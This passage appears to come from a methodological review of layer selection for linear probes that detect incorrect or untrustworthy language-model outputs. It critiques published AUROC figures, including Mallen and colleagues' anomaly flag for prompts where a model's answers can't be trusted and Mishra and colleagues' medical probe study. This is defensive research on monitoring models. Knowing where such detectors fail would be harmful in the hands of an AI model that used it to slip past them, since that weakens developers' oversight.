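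Mallen and colleagues combine layers for another purpose, flagging prompts on which the model's output can't be trusted. They collect the probe scores from all layers into one vector per question and record how these vectors vary on easy questions with Alice prompts. They then measure how unusual a new vector is, allowing for the correlations between layers. The method separated hard questions with Bob prompts from hard questions with Alice prompts with an AUROC of 0.95, without labelled examples of Bob's mistakes. Strictly, the method flags unusual inputs, and it may partly respond to the name in the prompt, which always differs between the two groups. Such a flag could still warn a developer that a detector is working outside the conditions in which it was tested.

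### The rules applied to one example

| Rule | Data needed | Layer | Target AUROC | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest source score, earliest in a tie | One labelled source | 14 | 0.78 | Trusts tiny differences in score |
| Highest source score, deepest in a tie | One labelled source | 20 | 0.61 | The same, and late layers may track the output |
| Earliest informative layer | One labelled source | 10 | 0.84 | Early layers may track wording |
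| Best average validation score | Several labelled sources | 20 | 0.61 | Never tests transfer |
| Leave one domain out | Several labelled sources | 10 | 0.84 | Sources may not differ in the way the target does |
| Twenty target labels | One labelled source and the labels | 10, or sometimes 14 | 0.84 or 0.78 | Noisy with many candidate layers |
| Average the layers | One labelled source | All three | 0.77 to 0.80 | Includes the bad layers |

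### Layers chosen on the test data

Published results often come from the layer that scored best on the same data used to evaluate it. This inflates the results because the choice relies on target labels that a developer may not have, and because it favors layers that scored well by chance.

Luck alone can considerably raise the best layer's measured AUROC. If 16 layers all have a true AUROC of 0.75 and the test set has 100 positive and 100 negative examples, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.034. The best of the 16 would then score about 0.81 on average if the errors were independent, and about 0.78 if they had a correlation of 0.8 between layers.

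The effect of the selection rule is clearest in Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They trained probes on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to judge whether an answer to a medical exam question was correct. The training questions were in textbook style. For the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had rewritten 100 other questions as a patient, a clinician making notes or an internet user might put them ("Most common etiology R-sided HF?"). Each question came with one correct and one incorrect answer. They report the average loss of AUROC between textbook style and the other three styles under three rules:

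| Rule | Labels used to choose the layer | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| The best layer for each model and style | All four styles | 0.095 |
| One layer per model, with the best average over the styles | All four styles | 0.080 |
| One layer per model, the best on textbook style | Textbook style only | 0.160 |

A developer who has only textbook questions can use only the last rule, which gives by far the largest loss. The paper's main results use 0.095.

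Choosing the best layer for each style gives the highest possible AUROC on every style, including textbook. A single compromise layer has a lower textbook score, so its score has less room to fall, and the figure of 0.080 doesn't mean that it detects errors better. Losses are easier to compare between the first and last rules, which seem to use the same layer for textbook style. If so, the 0.065 difference between them, apart from any part due to luck, is what the developer gives up on the other styles by choosing a layer without seeing them. In the example with 16 equally good layers, luck accounted for about 0.03.

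Mishra and colleagues call the choice of layer stable because a median of eight layers had confidence intervals that overlapped with the best layer's. But those intervals are wide (one runs from 0.74 to 0.85), so layers with overlapping intervals can still differ by enough to matter.

The rule for choosing a layer also affects their main conclusion, that a change of writing style matters much less than a change of dataset. They tested the textbook-trained probe on other exam questions using the layer that had been best on textbook style. AUROC fell by 0.21 on MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance exam questions, and by 0.12 on the medical part of MMLU, a general test of knowledge. They compare these drops with a drop of 0.095 for style, but that figure comes from layers chosen separately for each style. With the textbook layer throughout, the drop for style is 0.160, which is smaller than the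 drop on MedMCQA but larger than the drop on MMLU.

Choosing the layer separately for each new dataset helped little. On the MMLU questions, it raised the average AUROC from 0.653 to 0.669, so most of the loss on those questions has another cause. On MedMCQA, Mishra and colleagues report that it lowered AUROC from 0.561 to 0.503. The layer with the highest AUROC on a dataset can't score lower on that dataset than a fixed layer, so the reported drop must come from a different selection rule or a mistake.

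Researchers with labelled target data can keep a lucky choice of layer from inflating their results by choosing the layer on one half of the data and reporting results on the other. For a developer without target labels, the relevant result is the one from a layer chosen on source data alone. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* gives both this result and the one from the best layer in hindsight, and recommends reporting the difference as lost performance. If it had given only the best layer's result, the single-bug direction on BigCodeBench would have appeared to pick the correct program 36.8% of the time, well above chance, when a developer following the usual procedure would have got 19.6%.
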